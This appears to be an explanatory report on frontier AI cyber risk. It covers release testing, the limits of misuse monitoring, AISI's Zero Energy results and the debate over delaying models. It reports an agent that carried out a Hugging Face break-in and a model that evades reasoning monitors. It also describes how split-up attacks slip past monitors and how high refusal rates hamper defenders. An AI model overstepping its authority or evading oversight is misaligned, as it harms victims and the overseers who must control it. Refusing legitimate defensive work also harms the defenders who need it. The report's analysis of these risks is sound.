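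Developers' safety policies commonly specify when and how often to test a model, including after release, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. European rules require OpenAI to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk. These conditions matter more than the six-month schedule because, at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete would grow by a factor of 2.4 between reviews.

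### What monitoring can reveal

A developer can use monitoring to see which accounts keep asking for forbidden help, whether a jailbreak is spreading, and whether an agent is doing more than its user asked. OpenAI monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools and can stop a task automatically.

The developer cannot see what customers do with its model's answers or with other companies' models. If an attacker splits a job among several accounts or providers, each record may look harmless. It is also hard to infer intent from a request, because a defender and an attacker may ask for the same analysis of the same program.

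Since most users are honest, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 in a million tasks are malicious, and a monitor catches nine of them but also flags one in a thousand legitimate tasks. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms for nine real cases. When a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action. That is a reasonable check on an agent that has overstepped, but a malicious user would approve the action.

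A developer may observe no misuse because its monitors missed it. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in a week after its own agents carried it out. Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also become less useful, since OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded them better than its predecessor in some tests. A developer could estimate how much its monitors miss by having testers simulate misuse without warning the staff who watch for it, then recording how many cases the staff catch and how quickly.

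### The December result as a test case

AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card. The results gave OpenAI no reason to change the model's level, because it had already rated both Astra models Critical, its highest level. AISI considers the models' behaviour consistent with that rating, according to CursDeGuvernare. Mowshowitz suggests in thezvi that OpenAI may need a level above Critical. Without one, a large improvement in hacking ability cannot trigger stronger requirements through the classification.

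OpenAI may have known about the results before it released the model. AISI finished its runs on GPT-6.2 Astra four days before the system card came out, and the card included AISI's view of the model. If OpenAI had already taken the Zero Energy runs into account, it learned nothing new from their publication, though others did. If it had not, it should have compared them with what it assumed when it approved the release.

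AISI had tested the models without their safeguards, so the results were a good reason to test the public version's safeguards against the same kind of attack, but not to withdraw that version. Classifiers that detect a request for an exploit may miss a 15-hour intrusion in which most steps look like ordinary system administration. If testers with a normal account got the public model to complete a substantial part of such an attack, OpenAI would have strong grounds to restrict it.

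OpenAI also had reason to reassess vetted access, including for GPT-6 Astra, which had finished every uninterrupted run and which OpenAI had planned to offer more widely. An attacker who stole a single approved customer's account could get access to much of what AISI tested.

The NCSC advised other organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. Organisations whose plans assumed slower progress, as AISI's forecasts did, have less time to prepare than they thought.

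### The dispute over delay

The case for delay is that more testing reduces the chance of releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and a developer cannot undo an attack. OpenAI delayed Astra by some weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and used the time to strengthen and test its protections.

Delay and restriction also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates from frontier models. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models during the break-in. Some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to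 Daybreak Red customers*.

The benefits at stake may be large. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Of the Linux flaws, 588 were previously unknown. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, or under $1,300 per flaw. Independent checks of these results are still limited.

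OpenAI obtained those results before it offered GPT-6 Cyber to all its approved Daybreak Red customers, so they are a good argument for giving strong models to defenders early but a weak one for giving them to everyone. The remaining objection is that limited access may leave out some defenders. Maintainers of popular software can benefit from a small programme, but a local hospital still has to install the fixes and may have nobody on staff to apply for access. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, which could help if it also pays for people to do the repairs.

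Because of competition from open models, delaying a closed model's release can leave defenders less time to prepare. If open models arrive four to seven months after closed ones whatever a company does, a six-week delay uses up between a fifth and a third of that time. Defenders lose much less if vetted ones can use the model during the delay. A delay might even slow the open models down, to the extent that their developers learn from closed models' answers.

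The argument for releasing a model because a competitor will release first is strongest when the competitor's model is just as capable and less protected, since attackers could then switch to it. Even then, a second unprotected model would give attackers more capacity and another option if the first company tightened its rules. The argument doesn't justify releasing a model that was delayed because it exceeds its authority, since a competitor's release doesn't make that model safer.

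The length of a delay should depend on how the developer would use the time. Another month of capability tests would probably change nothing about the release of a model that OpenAI already rates Critical, but a month spent attacking the safeguards could change b severalfold. Vetted defenders could use the model during that month. Before it began, the developer could publish the highest bypass rate and the largest share of blocked legitimate work it would accept, so that the decision to stop testing didn't depend on commercial pressure or habitual caution.
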